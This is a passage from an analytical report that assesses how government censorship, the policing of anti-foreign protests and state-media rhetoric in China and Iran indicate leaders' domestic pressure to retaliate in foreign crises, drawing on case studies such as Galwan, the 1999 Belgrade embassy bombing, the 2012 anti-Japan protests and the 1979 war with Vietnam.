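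The drop may also have a more ordinary explanation. It happened on a Saturday, when Weibo may have had fewer censors on duty while many more people were posting. King and colleagues' findings give some reason to doubt this, since censors on the blogs and forums they studied removed a larger share of sensitive posts during bursts. A researcher could test this explanation by checking whether censorship of unrelated subjects also fell that day and on other Saturdays.

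### Whether central orders drive deletion

The speed of deletion suggests coordination. King and colleagues argue that officials and companies could hardly remove most targeted posts within a day, across so many sites, unless they could agree quickly on what to delete. In the *Southern Weekly* case, for example, a leaked order attributed to the central propaganda department is dated 3 January, the same day as the first instruction to Weibo's censors.

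But Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, found that Weibo disobeyed 16% of the government directives in the leaked documents, mainly because it feared censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. One entry from the *Southern Weekly* affair contains an instruction to staff to be no stricter than Tencent. If users found Weibo dull and moved to another platform, Weibo would lose advertising money.

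Censorship orders also come from many parts of the government. Weibo's came through an employee who dealt with many agencies, and the former censor told CPJ that even the Ministry of Agriculture could have posts removed. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, describes a report on a separate internet firewall in Henan province, which came to light in 2025. The national firewall disproportionately blocks pornography and news, but the largest share of Henan's blocks fell on business and finance sites, possibly because the province had recently suffered a banking scandal. The Henan firewall shows that local officials can censor for reasons of their own, though it isn't direct evidence about social-media posts because it blocks websites.

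Platforms probably have less freedom on the most dangerous subjects. After a deadly attack on a police station in Xinjiang in July 2011, Weibo's managers warned that the police were watching and told everyone to be careful. A foreign strike on Chinese territory would surely get similar treatment. A sudden change in censorship on one platform may be a commercial decision, but the same change on several competing platforms within a few hours would be hard to explain without a government order.

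Leaked directives can settle some of these cases, but China Digital Times, a website that collects them, warns that their wording and dates may be inexact. Officials sometimes give orders orally, and the date on a directive may be the date of the leak. An error of two days could make it look as if Beijing had encouraged anger that it was reacting to.

### Whether loosening is deliberate and meant to build pressure

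Censors may delete few posts at the start of a crisis because the government hasn't decided what to do. Senior officials have to agree on a line, several agencies have to pass it on, and the platforms have to turn it into instructions. If thousands of calls for revenge are still online six hours after an attack, officials may not yet have met to discuss a response.

The deletion rate can also fall while the rules stay the same. Suppose censors remove 80% of posts about protests and 10% of all other posts. If half the posts on a dispute concern protests, the overall deletion rate is 45%. If people then lose interest in marching and just insult the foreign government, the share of posts about protests might fall to a tenth, which would lower the overall rate to 17%. An analyst can avoid mistaking this drop for looser censorship by comparing deletion rates for the same kind of post before and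 after it.

Officials who deliberately loosen censorship may be preparing for a settlement rather than a confrontation. King and colleagues studied a surprise agreement between China and Vietnam over the South China Sea, announced on 25 June 2011. Censorship of posts about the issue rose sharply during the dispute, and news reports gave no hint of a settlement. Then, in the days before the announcement, censorship fell sharply. Over the last five days, the gap between actual censorship and the level projected from the earlier trend was larger than in any other five-day period the researchers tried.

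They found similar gaps before Ai Weiwei's arrest, when censorship rose, and before the demotion of Bo Xilai's police chief in 2012. They acknowledge that they had only three cases and examined them after the fact. They also chose events already known to be surprises, so the results don't show how often censorship changes sharply and nothing follows. Still, anyone who took the fall in censorship in June 2011 as a sign that Beijing was stirring up anger would have expected a confrontation, but a peace agreement followed.

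Cases from other disputes are no more consistent:

| Dispute | What the authorities did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, June 2011 | Censorship plummeted | An agreement within days |
| Japan, August 2012 | Censorship plummeted for a day, then was mostly high | Street protests, then a worse dispute in September |
| India, 2017 | Officials publicised the standoff and warned of public impatience | Both sides pulled back |
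| India, 2020 | Officials limited news of the clash | Talks, and a partial pullback the next February |

In these four cases, whether the authorities censored discussion would have been a poor guide on its own to what came next. They let people talk before two settlements and one escalation, and kept them quiet before a third settlement. Four cases can't establish a rule, and analysts know about these partly because they were unusual.

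Which posts the censors spare can help show whether leaders are under real pressure to retaliate. Leaders who only want to look constrained can safely tolerate insults against the foreign country. Posts that call the leaders cowards are more dangerous to them, so if those stay up for days on several platforms, the leaders are probably either confident that they can control the anger or already inclined to act on it. Leaders under real pressure would have good reason to delete such posts. If censors suddenly deleted posts that blame the leaders but left up posts that blame the foreigners, that would be a more worrying sign than a general loosening of censorship. It would still be weak evidence, because a government under little pressure might delete those posts out of habit.

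### The Galwan clash

On 15 June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, on the disputed border between the two countries. India soon announced that 20 of its soldiers had died. China gave no figure for its own dead until eight months later. Chubb's account of the crisis describes how Beijing tried to keep public knowledge to a minimum, but leaves open how the public would have reacted to full coverage.

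The lack of public uproar in China has two possible explanations. Perhaps most people cared little about a remote border and would have left the matter to the army. Or perhaps many would have demanded revenge if they had known that Chinese soldiers had died, and the authorities prevented this by hiding the deaths. Either would probably produce a quiet internet. If an analyst starts by thinking the two equally likely, and expects quiet in 90% of cases under the first and 80% under the second, seeing quiet raises the probability of the first only from 50% to 53%.

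The effort officials put into hiding the number of casualties is better evidence, because they have little reason to hide something they expect people to ignore. Hu Xijin, then editor of the *Global Times*, wrote at the time that, as he understood it, Beijing was withholding the number so that people in the two countries would not compare losses and become angrier. He presented this as goodwill towards India. He may have been right, but a government that had lost soldiers would have found his explanation convenient whatever its real motives. Armies also hide casualties to protect military secrets or to avoid looking weak.

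On 19 February 2021, China announced that four of its soldiers had died and honoured them as heroes. Nine days earlier, the two armies had begun to withdraw from Pangong Lake, another part of the border. If Beijing had wanted to use public anger to strengthen its bargaining position against India, it would have publicised the deaths during the standoff. The delay is more consistent with leaders wanting freedom to settle and releasing the news once it could do less harm. The authorities also punished people who questioned the official account. A court sentenced Qiu Ziming, a blogger with more than two million followers, to eight months in prison for posts doubting the number of dead and criticising the commander's conduct.

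Neither the delay nor the sentence shows how strong the demand for retaliation would have been. The authorities may have overestimated it, since they could not observe how people would react to unpublished news. They might have punished Qiu for insulting the army even if nobody had wanted revenge.

In June 2020, both explanations implied that Beijing could hold back in the short term, either because the public didn't care about Chinese losses or because it didn't know about them. The difference would have mattered if the news had got out. A leaked video of Chinese bodies might have changed little if the public didn't care, but if people simply hadn't known, it could have created within hours the pressure that the censors had been preventing. A foreign government that wanted the crisis to end therefore had a reason not to publicise Chinese losses, even if doing so would have embarrassed Beijing.

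Beijing could hide the deaths at Galwan because the fighting took place in a high valley with few civilian witnesses, and the authorities could pressure the soldiers' families. It could not hide an attack if a million people had heard the explosion. Censors could still delete posts about it, but people would already know, so deletion would do less to keep them from blaming their leaders for not retaliating.

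## What it means when a government permits or blocks anti-foreign protest

Once people know about an attack, some may want to march on the attacker's embassy, and the government must decide whether to let them. Foreigners can see that decision more easily than what censors delete. They may also learn more from it, because a crowd can endanger the government that allowed it to gather.

Jessica Chen Weiss developed this idea in her dissertation, *Powerful patriots*, and in a later article. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues roughly as follows:

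1. A crowd that gathers to denounce a foreign country can turn on its own government.
2. Police can stop a protest fairly easily before it starts. Once people fill the streets, breaking up the crowd is dangerous and makes the government look unpatriotic.
3. Leaders who expect to compromise therefore have good reason to stop protests early, and those who allow them are accepting a risk for the sake of the dispute.
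4. With crowds in the streets, a concession becomes more dangerous, because people may blame the leaders who made it.
5. Foreign governments see this and have more reason to make concessions themselves.

Blocking a protest also hurts leaders, who lose some of their patriotic credentials when they send police against patriots. Foreigners can therefore take the ban as a sign that the leaders want to settle.

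### Why a risky sign is worth more than words

Nationalist protesters sometimes turn against their own government. Krosin and Shaver (2024), in *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs*, cite Azerbaijan in 1992. After Armenian forces massacred hundreds of civilians in the town of Khojaly, crowds in the capital demanded an aggressive response. President Ayaz Mutallibov seemed conciliatory and said that opposition parties had inflated the death toll. Protesters called for his resignation, and he stepped down within a week, although he had been preparing a counter-offensive. This is close to what leaders might fear after an attack, but Azerbaijan was a newly independent state with an organised opposition, and its government controlled far less than China's does.

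Krosin and Shaver's Chinese example is weaker. Party elders removed the general secretary, Hu Yaobang, after student protests in 1986. Krosin and Shaver trace those protests to the government's weak response to anti-Japanese demonstrations the year before, but the students were marching mainly for political reform.

Hu's case does show a foreign leader acting on the danger. The Japanese prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, stopped visiting the Yasukuni shrine, which honours 14 leading war criminals among Japan's war dead. Weiss (2012), in *Nationalism and Anti-Japan Demonstrations in China*, quotes him explaining that he wanted to strengthen Hu against conservative critics, whose victory would have been a great loss to Japan. An attacker that would be glad to see the government fall has no such reason to make concessions.

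Allowing an anti-foreign protest is a believable sign that leaders plan to stand firm, because it puts them at risk. As an invented example, suppose unrest would do 100 units of harm to the leaders, and a protest has a 5% chance of causing it. The expected harm from allowing the protest is then 5 units. Leaders who plan to stand firm expect the crowd to improve their bargaining position by 8 units, so they allow it. Leaders who plan to settle soon would gain only 2, so they send the police to stop it. Foreigners learn nothing from a furious statement, because either kind of leader can issue one without risk.

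Whether a government allows a protest indicates how firm its leader is only while the risk of unrest stays within a certain range. If better policing cuts the chance of unrest to 1%, the expected loss from a protest is 1 unit, and both firm and flexible leaders allow it. If the public becomes so restive that the chance rises to 10%, the expected loss is 10 units, and neither allows it. In both situations, foreigners can't tell the two kinds of leader apart by whether a protest takes place.

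Even a believable sign of resolve doesn't prove that leaders are constrained. If a crowd is just as likely to turn on them whether they stand firm or give in, allowing the protest shows how much they care about the dispute but doesn't change their later choice. If the crowd would turn on them only for giving in, allowing the protest makes restraint more dangerous. Fearon later called the first kind of signal sinking costs and the second tying hands. Leaders who could easily have stopped a protest but allowed it were also not constrained when they made that decision, though they may be a week later.

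### Belgrade in 1999 and Hainan in 2001

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had meant to hit another building and blamed faulty maps. Many Chinese people did not believe this, and crowds gathered outside American missions in several cities the next day.

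Universities in Beijing provided buses to take students to the embassy district. Police let demonstrators throw stones at the American embassy, and the siege kept the ambassador, James Sasser, inside for several days. In Chengdu, protesters set fire to the consul general's residence. Hu Jintao, then vice-president, went on television on 9 May to support lawful protest and warn people not to go too far.

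The timing made the crowds more dangerous to the government. The tenth anniversary of the 1989 crackdown was less than a month away, and about 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement had surrounded the leaders' compound in April. If the police had stopped students from protesting against the Americans, the students might have protested against the government instead.

Beijing suspended military contacts and human-rights talks with the United States and demanded an apology. President Clinton apologised publicly, Chinese television broadcast the apology on 11 May, and the protests soon ended. The United States later agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for damage to the building.

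On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China detained its 24 crew members for 11 days.

This time the government stopped people from protesting. In *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014), an interview in The Diplomat, Weiss quotes John Keefe, an assistant to the American ambassador. Keefe recalled that students wanted to demonstrate but "the government forbade them from taking such action". He also said the government repeatedly stressed that the incident should not become a major affair in relations between the two countries. China released the crew after the ambassador signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

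Weiss concludes that China's handling of protest changed what American officials believed about its resolve. The protests in 1999 convinced them that Chinese leaders faced real anger and would hold out for a satisfactory apology, while the ban on protests in 2001 reassured them that Beijing wanted a way out. She relied largely on what participants said and wrote afterwards. She conducted more than 100 interviews for her dissertation, including with officials, activists and protest leaders. For the article she also used published accounts by Americans, including Keefe and Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific in 2001.

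Officials who know how a crisis ended may remember the signs as clearer than they were. Keefe's account also suggests that the Americans had evidence besides the ban, since Chinese officials were telling them directly that they wanted to contain the dispute. It is hard to say how much the ban added to those statements.

The two crises also differed in ways that could explain both the policing and the outcome. Bombs killed three civilians in an embassy, whereas the pilot died in a collision that each side blamed on the other. In 2001 Beijing was holding 24 Americans, which gave it plenty of leverage without protests. It was also close to joining the World Trade Organization and was bidding for the 2008 Olympics.

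The Belgrade bombing is the closest case in this research to a foreign strike on China, and China did not retaliate militarily. Beijing allowed violent protests for several days, then accepted an apology and later compensation. The protests were a sign that Beijing would hold out for better terms, and an American official who took them as a warning of armed reprisal would have been wrong.

Weiss's dissertation lists other protests that Beijing allowed or stopped. Their outcomes point the same way:

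| Year | Target and main grievance | What Beijing did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Japan: Nakasone's visit to Yasukuni | Tolerated protests | Nakasone stopped his visits |
| 1990 | Japan: disputed islands | Banned protests | The dispute subsided |
| 1996 | Japan: disputed islands | Banned protests | The dispute subsided |
| 1999 | United States: embassy bombing | Permitted protests | An apology and compensation |
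| 2001 | United States: aircraft collision | Repressed protests | A letter of regret and the crew's release |
| 2003 | United States: invasion of Iraq | Permitted protests | China opposed the war diplomatically |
| 2005 | Japan: textbooks and its bid for a permanent Security Council seat | Tolerated protests | Japan's bid failed |

China seems to have banned protests when it wanted to keep a dispute small. It permitted them when it took a harder diplomatic line, except in 2003, when it had little at stake. China didn't use force in any of these disputes, so an analyst can't learn from them how to recognise the much rarer situation in which leaders are about to use force.

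### The 2012 protests city by city

The largest wave of protests came in 2012, during the dispute over the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands. In August, the South China Morning Post's *Beijing approves anti-Japan protests while avoiding deeper row with Tokyo* quoted analysts who thought the government was tacitly approving protests as a bargaining chip, provided they stayed out of Beijing and did not turn violent. By mid-September, after the Japanese government had bought three of the islands, protests had reached Beijing and turned violent.

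The chief executive of the campaign group Index on Censorship, who was in Beijing at the time, recalls in the group's article *Beijing is punishing Japan* (2025) that thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, gathered outside the Japanese embassy. Rioters elsewhere attacked Japanese shops and cars. In Xi'an, someone smashed the skull of Li Jianli, a 51-year-old who owned a Japanese car. Police arrested Cai Yang, a 21-year-old migrant plasterer who earned about $34 a day, according to ChinaFile's *Fragments of Cai Yang's Life* (2012). Some protesters accused Beijing of being too soft on Japan, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese leaders may come to regret anti-Japan protests* warned that this could leave Xi Jinping's incoming leadership with fewer options.

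On 19 September, Weiss cited reports of protests in as many as 120 cities. Wallace and Weiss later assembled a dataset of 377 protests in 208 of China's 287 prefectural cities (72%). Even if a few of those protests took place after she wrote, an analyst following the news would have missed dozens of cities.

Wallace and Weiss studied why some cities had protests and others didn't. State-led patriotism made protest more likely, and so did large numbers of students and migrants, who tend to have fewer family and career commitments. Protests were also more likely where local leaders were well established, and less likely in cities with more unemployed graduates or larger ethnic minority populations.

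The finding about graduates is the most useful for judging who was in control. Cities with many unemployed graduates had fewer protests, which suggests that local officials feared a crowd might turn on them and stopped people from gathering. If the protests had been entirely spontaneous, there would probably have been more of them in these cities, where many educated young people had grievances and free time. Unemployment should have made little difference if Beijing had simply ordered cities to produce crowds. Other explanations are possible, since cities with many unemployed graduates differ from the rest in other ways.

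The protests also happened around the same time, which would be hard to explain if each city's officials had decided independently. The central government probably signaled that protest was acceptable, and local officials then decided how much they dared to allow. A riot in one provincial city and calm in another may therefore reflect differences in how cautious their police chiefs were.

Foreign diplomats and journalists are concentrated in the cities where protests are hardest to judge. Weiss noted at the time that protests in Beijing and Shanghai seemed more orchestrated than those in cities such as Xi'an, Shenzhen and Qingdao. She later advised foreigners not to draw conclusions from a few large cities, where protests might be scripted or absent. A simultaneous change in many cities is better evidence of a central decision. On 17 September, the Chinese government promised to protect Japanese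 citizens and property, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China and Japan Turn the Screw over Island Dispute*. Two days later, Beijing police texted residents to stay away from the embassy, and protests subsided across the country.

Japan kept the islands despite the largest anti-foreign protests in decades, and China began regularly sending government ships into the surrounding waters. China's leaders stayed in power even though they neither won the concession the crowds demanded nor went to war for it.

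### Crowds that foreigners doubt

If a government can end a nationwide wave of protest within days, foreigners may reasonably ask how much danger the protests ever posed to it. Many suspect that the crowds are not genuine. JIIA's *Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi’s Remarks and Japan–China–Taiwan Relations* (2026), from a Japanese foreign-policy institute, says that China "organized" the demonstrations of 2012. A Japanese government that believes this will see the crowds as an instrument of Chinese policy rather than a limit on it. Chinese activists can be just as cynical. One told Weiss that "the government uses us when it suits their purpose" and suppresses them when it doesn't.

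Weiss accepts that police instructions to march in orderly groups and stick to approved slogans can make a protest look insincere. But she argues that officials often stage-manage protests because they are afraid of real anger, so a heavily managed march could be a sign of danger. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. An analyst who takes loose policing as a sign that the government is running a risk, and tight policing as a sign that it fears one, could find evidence of pressure in almost any crowd. The analyst would need other evidence to decide whether the pressure was real, such as whether unapproved groups tried to join the march and what the police did to them.

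Anger that a government stirs up can still limit its choices later. Condoleezza Rice, a former American secretary of state, wrote in her memoir that China would repeatedly stir up nationalism through state media and then have less room for manoeuvre. Evidence that a state started the anger therefore doesn't prove that it can stop it, although China did stop the anti-Japanese protests in 2012.

Game theorists have modeled when such protests should sway a foreign government. Krosin and Shaver describe a 2018 model by Ding in which foreigners don't know who the protesters are. In their own model, the ruler creates nationalist sentiment by controlling the news. Citizens will protest only if they think the dispute matters greatly to the ruler. The ruler publicly sets how often the media will say the dispute matters greatly to him when it doesn't. Each citizen then decides whether following the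 news is worth the effort and whether to protest. A larger crowd is more likely to make the foreign enemy back down, but it is also more likely to turn on the ruler.

Let *φ* be the chance that the dispute really matters to the ruler, *β* the chance that the media exaggerate when it doesn't, and *λ* the cost of following the news. A citizen who hears that the dispute matters will believe it with probability

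*φ* / (*φ* + (1 − *φ*)*β*)

Citizens follow the news, and march if it is alarming, only when their reluctance to protest is below

(*φ* − *λ*) / (*φ* + (1 − *φ*)*β*)

Both figures fall as *β* rises, so exaggeration makes people less willing to march. In one of their illustrations, Krosin and Shaver set *φ* at 0.5 and *λ* at 0.1, and spread citizens' reluctance evenly between 0.6 and 1. The chance that the enemy backs down is the square root of the share of citizens who march, and the chance that the crowd turns on the ruler is that share squared. Working this through for different levels of exaggeration gives:

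| How often the media exaggerate | Chance of a protest | Share of citizens who march | Chance the enemy backs down if they do | Chance the crowd turns on the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 50% | 71% | 25% |
| 12% of the time | 56% | 29% | 53% | 8% |
| 20% of the time | 60% | 17% | 41% | 3% |
| A third of the time or more | 0% | 0% | – | – |

With the payoffs in that illustration, the ruler does best by exaggerating about 12% of the time. Honest media would bring out larger crowds, but a quarter of them would turn against the ruler. With heavier propaganda, everyone would stay home, because people would ignore news they learned nothing from.

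This goes against the usual assumption that more propaganda leads to more protest. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore, bellicose state media helped stoke the 2012 protests. That fits the model only if people still found the coverage informative. The model also leaves out other reasons for joining a march, such as a university providing transport.

Krosin and Shaver find that rulers have less reason to mobilize protesters when they are likely to win a war, because they can fight instead of risking unrest, and more reason when war would do them more harm. By this logic, mass protest is partly a substitute for force, and a government preparing to retaliate might block protests.

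But the model assumes much of what Weiss set out to explain. It assumes that the foreign enemy becomes more likely to back down as the crowd grows, without modeling the enemy's reasoning. The chance that the crowd turns on the ruler is also the same whether the ruler fights or gives in, so protest never commits the ruler to fighting. A ruler who cares little about the dispute will back down if the enemy stands firm, however large the crowd. Krosin and Shaver call the risk that the crowd turns on the ruler an audience cost, but Fearon's leaders incur audience costs only for backing down.

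### Rallies organised by the state in Iran

Iran's government holds anti-American rallies every year, including one on 4 November, the anniversary of the 1979 seizure of the American embassy. State bodies bring in employees and schoolchildren, and the crowd chants slogans that have hardly changed in decades. Because these rallies take place whatever the government plans to do, they have a diagnostic value of about 1. Rallies that the authorities call in wartime are nearly as uninformative. Large crowds marched in Tehran after Friday prayers on 20 June 2025, a week into the war with Israel, and four days later Iran observed a ceasefire.

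Weiss noted that Iran's leaders, like those of Egypt and Syria, have encouraged some anti-foreign protests and repressed others. But after security forces killed thousands of anti-government protesters in January 2026, a crowd the state had not selected would be very dangerous to it. The government is likely to allow only rallies it can fill with its own supporters, and these pose too little risk to the government to show much resolve.

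Some crowds are harder to classify. After an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani on 3 January 2020, the Iranian state organised funeral processions in several cities, and enormous crowds came, many of them plainly grieving. Five days after his death, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It had warned the Iraqi government beforehand, and the missiles killed nobody. An analyst who judged the pressure to retaliate by the size of the crowds might have expected a much more severe attack.

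Hours after the missile attack, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. When the government admitted this three days later, crowds in Tehran and other cities denounced their own leaders. The funerals were a poor guide to how safe the government would be from its public even a week later.

An organised crowd can still be evidence of pressure from the elite. In November 2011, demonstrators who included members of the Basij, a militia under the Revolutionary Guards, stormed the British embassy in Tehran. The foreign ministry expressed regret. The attack suggested that hardliners with powerful friends were willing to damage relations with Britain more than the diplomats wished, though it didn't show what ordinary Iranians wanted. After an attack on Iran, an analyst should therefore find out which organisation supplied the marchers and whether its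 commanders want the same response as the president.

### When nobody marches

China has had no anti-foreign protests since 2012 as large as that year's. In July 2016, after an international tribunal rejected China's claims in the South China Sea, small local groups picketed KFC branches in several cities, and state media rebuked them. In 2017 there were minor local protests outside shops owned by the South Korean company Lotte, which had provided land for an American missile-defence system.

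The clearest test came in November 2025, when the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested in parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force. CSIS's *Escalating Japan-China Tensions* recounts that China's foreign minister said Japan had crossed a red line. Beijing issued travel warnings and restricted flights and trade, but there were no demonstrations outside Japanese missions, according to the columnist Maciej Gaca.

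Some observers think the Chinese public has changed. Bucknell University's *Why China Is Turning Down the Nationalist Heat in Its Row with Japan* (2026) cites the political scientist Zhiqun Zhu's view that Chinese people have become more sophisticated and cosmopolitan. *Chinese shoppers can't get enough of Disney's Zootopia* (Chan, 2026) reports that consumerism seems to outweigh nationalism even during disputes with Japan and the United States. A commentator quoted by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) says boycotts have faded because Japanese brands no longer matter much to Chinese shoppers.

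These accounts may explain why people still buy Japanese goods, but Chinese attitudes to Japan have not softened much. The Strategist's *China’s anti-Japan sentiment is rising, but it’s nothing new* gives annual survey figures in which unfavourable views rose from 64.5% in 2012 to 92.8% in 2013, fell to 62.6% by 2023, then jumped to 87.7% in 2024. Hostility was therefore higher shortly before the dispute with Takaichi than in 2012, the year of the riots. A friendlier public can't explain the lack of street protests during that dispute, though people may dislike Japan without feeling strongly enough to march.

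Fear of losing control is a better explanation. The Polish research institute OSW thinks the party has relied on propaganda and avoided mass mobilisation because youth unemployment is high and the economy is weak. That fits Wallace and Weiss's finding that protests were rarer in cities with more unemployed graduates. If officials in every large city now worry about losing control as much as officials in those cities did in 2012, we would expect few protests anywhere.

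The subject of the dispute may matter just as much. The protests of 2012 were about islands, but Takaichi's remarks were about Taiwan, and Beijing has long kept people from marching over Taiwan. It prevented protests when Taiwan elected a president from a pro-independence party in 2000 and re-elected him in 2004. In 2010 an online petition against American arms sales to Taiwan disappeared after people called for street protests. Weiss wrote in 2014 that such protests could alienate Taiwanese voters and force the Chinese government to take military action. If she is right, leaders restrict protest most on the issue where it would be most likely to limit their options.

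The lack of street protests did not mean that Beijing wanted to settle with Takaichi. Takahara, in *How dangerous is the current China-Japan rift*, compares the dispute with those of 2010 and 2012 but thinks it is now hard for China to change course.

In August 2026, Akita saw no sign of the pressure easing (*How China's Japan-bashing is indirectly targeting Washington*, 2026). He also reported that Xi had abruptly turned to stern complaints about Japanese rearmament in otherwise friendly meetings with foreign leaders. Xi had no domestic audience in those meetings, which suggests that the hard line is at least partly his own preference.

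New provocations in 2026 don't seem to have changed China's policy on protest. After a member of Japan's armed forces entered the Chinese embassy in Tokyo with a knife, China Daily's *China calls on Japan to thoroughly investigate embassy intrusion* (2026) reported that Beijing was still demanding a thorough investigation at the end of August. In July the state broadcaster CCTV showed a rally about the intrusion, but it took place in Tokyo, where Japanese demonstrators criticised their own government for not apologising. In early December, after a killing at a Tokyo subway station, Japanese nationalists demonstrated outside the Chinese embassy. *Tokyo cannot shirk responsibility for right-wing provocations at Chinese Embassy* (2026), a *Global Times* editorial on People's Daily Online, condemned them and warned against politicising a crime.

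If Beijing now almost never allows large protests, an analyst can learn almost nothing from their absence. Suppose the analyst thinks leaders are equally likely to stand firm or settle. If leaders used to allow large protests in 60% of the disputes where they stood firm and 10% of those where they settled, the absence of one would have lowered the chance that they would stand firm from 50% to 31%. If those rates have fallen to 5% and 1%, the absence of one lowers that chance only to 49%. A large protest would still raise it to 83%, but the analyst may wait many years to see one.

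A government's efforts to stop a protest are more informative than the absence of protest, because they show that people wanted to march. Chinese police have detained activists the night before a planned demonstration and dispersed crowds as soon as they formed. In 1996, large crowds in Hong Kong protested over the Diaoyu/Senkaku Islands while the mainland authorities banned demonstrations, which suggested that mainlanders might have marched too if they could. That comparison has not been possible since Hong Kong's national security law of 2020.

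After an attack, foreign diplomats could look for closed campuses, extra police around embassies and calls to march that disappear within minutes. If police turn back large groups heading to an embassy, the leaders are accepting blame at home to keep the dispute under control. If nobody tries to march, the leaders have not accepted that blame, and foreigners have little reason to assume the leaders want to settle.

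## What the tone of state media predicts

When police keep people off the streets, foreigners can still study what the state prints and broadcasts. During the Second World War, a unit of the U.S. Federal Communications Commission tried to infer from Nazi propaganda what Germany's leaders expected and planned. The political scientist Alexander George later compared the unit's inferences with captured German records in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959).

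### Checking wartime guesses against captured records

The analysts reasoned backwards from a change in the propaganda to what the propagandists hoped to achieve by it, and from there to what the leaders must have believed or intended. If German radio stopped promising victory at a besieged city, for example, the propagandists probably wanted to prepare listeners for bad news, so the leaders probably expected to lose the city. The analysts did not rely mainly on word counts, because a phrase that appeared once in an unusual place could matter more than one that appeared every day.

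George judged most of the inferences he could check to be correct. That is encouraging, but high accuracy means little unless the inferences were hard to get right. An analyst who reports every week that no new offensive is coming will be right most weeks. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1956) addresses the harder problem of predicting an opponent's next initiative. Leaders who plan a surprise have good reason not to tell their propagandists, so the propaganda may contain no sign of it.

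In 1943, Nazi propaganda promised Germans that a new weapon would avenge the Allied bombing of their cities. British analysts reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not raise his own people's hopes if he expected to disappoint them, so they concluded that the weapon was real. The first V-1 flying bombs hit London in June 1944. By the same reasoning, a promise of revenge that a government repeats to its own people deserves more attention than a threat it publishes only in English.

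According to the bookseller AbeBooks, a later study applied George's method to North Vietnamese propaganda during Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign. It found signs that the bombing had little effect on the leaders' calculations. American officials could have used that finding at the time.

### Who speaks for the Chinese leadership

Chinese newspapers print a great deal about foreign disputes, and most of it doesn't commit the leaders to anything. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, separate authoritative commentary, which speaks for the leadership, from the rest. They rank official utterances in three parallel columns:

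| Level | Leaders | Official protests | *People's Daily* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| Second | Politburo member or vice-premier | Foreign ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Third | Minister or head of a Central Committee department | Foreign ministry spokesman's statement | Observer article |
| Lowest | Provincial party chief or governor | Remark at a foreign ministry briefing | Other "quasi-authoritative" commentary |

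*People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. Its unsigned editorials and articles signed "this newspaper's commentator" speak for the committee, but articles under an ordinary journalist's name do not. The army's newspaper also publishes editorials, but they are at least a step further from the central leadership. Xinhua, the state news agency, speaks for the leadership only when it says it has been authorised to make an announcement.

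Formats also change. The observer article vanished from *People's Daily* after the 1960s and reappeared in August 1999, during a crisis over Taiwan. An analyst with an old list of formats might have missed it.

The *Global Times* belongs to *People's Daily*, but it does not speak for the leadership. In May 2021 its editor, Hu Xijin, wrote on Twitter that Chinese missiles would probably hit military bases in Australia if Australian troops fought in the Taiwan Strait. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) explains why this was not a serious official threat. Hu was talking about a hypothetical war. He wrote in English, Chinese-language state media did not repeat the threat widely, and no official or military action backed it up. The defence ministry criticised Australia that month but threatened nothing. RAND suggests that such outbursts show what people in China are allowed to propose, and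 that the range of permitted proposals had widened to include military conflict with Australia.

Officials can also withdraw that permission. Hu, who had retired as editor by then, fell silent on Chinese social media for more than a month in 2024, according to Global Voices' *China's top nationalist influencer Hu Xijin silenced for over a month* (2024). Many users welcomed his silence. A government that can silence its loudest nationalist so easily is not under much pressure from him, which is relevant when reading his 2026 article about data centres.

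### Warnings before the war with Vietnam

Godwin and Miller also list the phrases China has used to hint at force, roughly from mildest to strongest. Near the bottom of the scale, China warns that the other side is "playing with fire" and that China "cannot stand idly by". Further up, it declares that its "forbearance has limits" and that the opponent will "meet the punishment it deserves". Near the top, it tells the opponent not to complain later that it was not clearly warned.

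The clearest example is the border dispute with Vietnam in 1978 and 1979. In July 1978, provincial officials protested about incidents on the border. A vice foreign minister raised the complaints in talks in Hanoi in August and September, and the foreign ministry began issuing strong protests in its own name in late October. On 7 November it said that China had shown "the greatest restraint and forbearance" and that Vietnam should not mistake this for weakness. Three days later, the *People's Daily* asked Vietnam in an editorial how far it would go and said that China would wait and see.

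On 25 December another editorial, headed "Our Forbearance Is Limited", used several of the strongest phrases together. It said Vietnam had gone far enough and that China meant what it said. Chinese troops invaded 54 days later, on 17 February 1979. A government statement that day said China had been forced to counterattack.

Godwin and Miller conclude that the December editorial reflected a decision to use force. They point out that the language hardened as a larger contest over Vietnamese power in the region escalated. The November editorial came just after Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union, and the December one coincided with Vietnam's full-scale assault on Cambodia. An analyst who looked only at the border incidents would have struggled to explain why China grew so much angrier in those weeks.

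Nothing in this sequence suggests that the public forced the leaders to attack. The warnings gave Vietnam a chance to back down and prepared a justification for Chinese and foreign audiences. A foreign government could have used the warnings to predict the war without learning anything about domestic pressure.

### How often nothing followed

Godwin and Miller discuss nine crises in which China used these warnings:

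| Crisis | Warnings | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | An early, rudimentary version | Entered the war |
| India, 1961–62 | More than a year of protests and commentary | Attacked in October 1962 |
| American forces in Vietnam, 1965–68 | Similar to those over Korea | Sent troops to North Vietnam but avoided open war with the United States |
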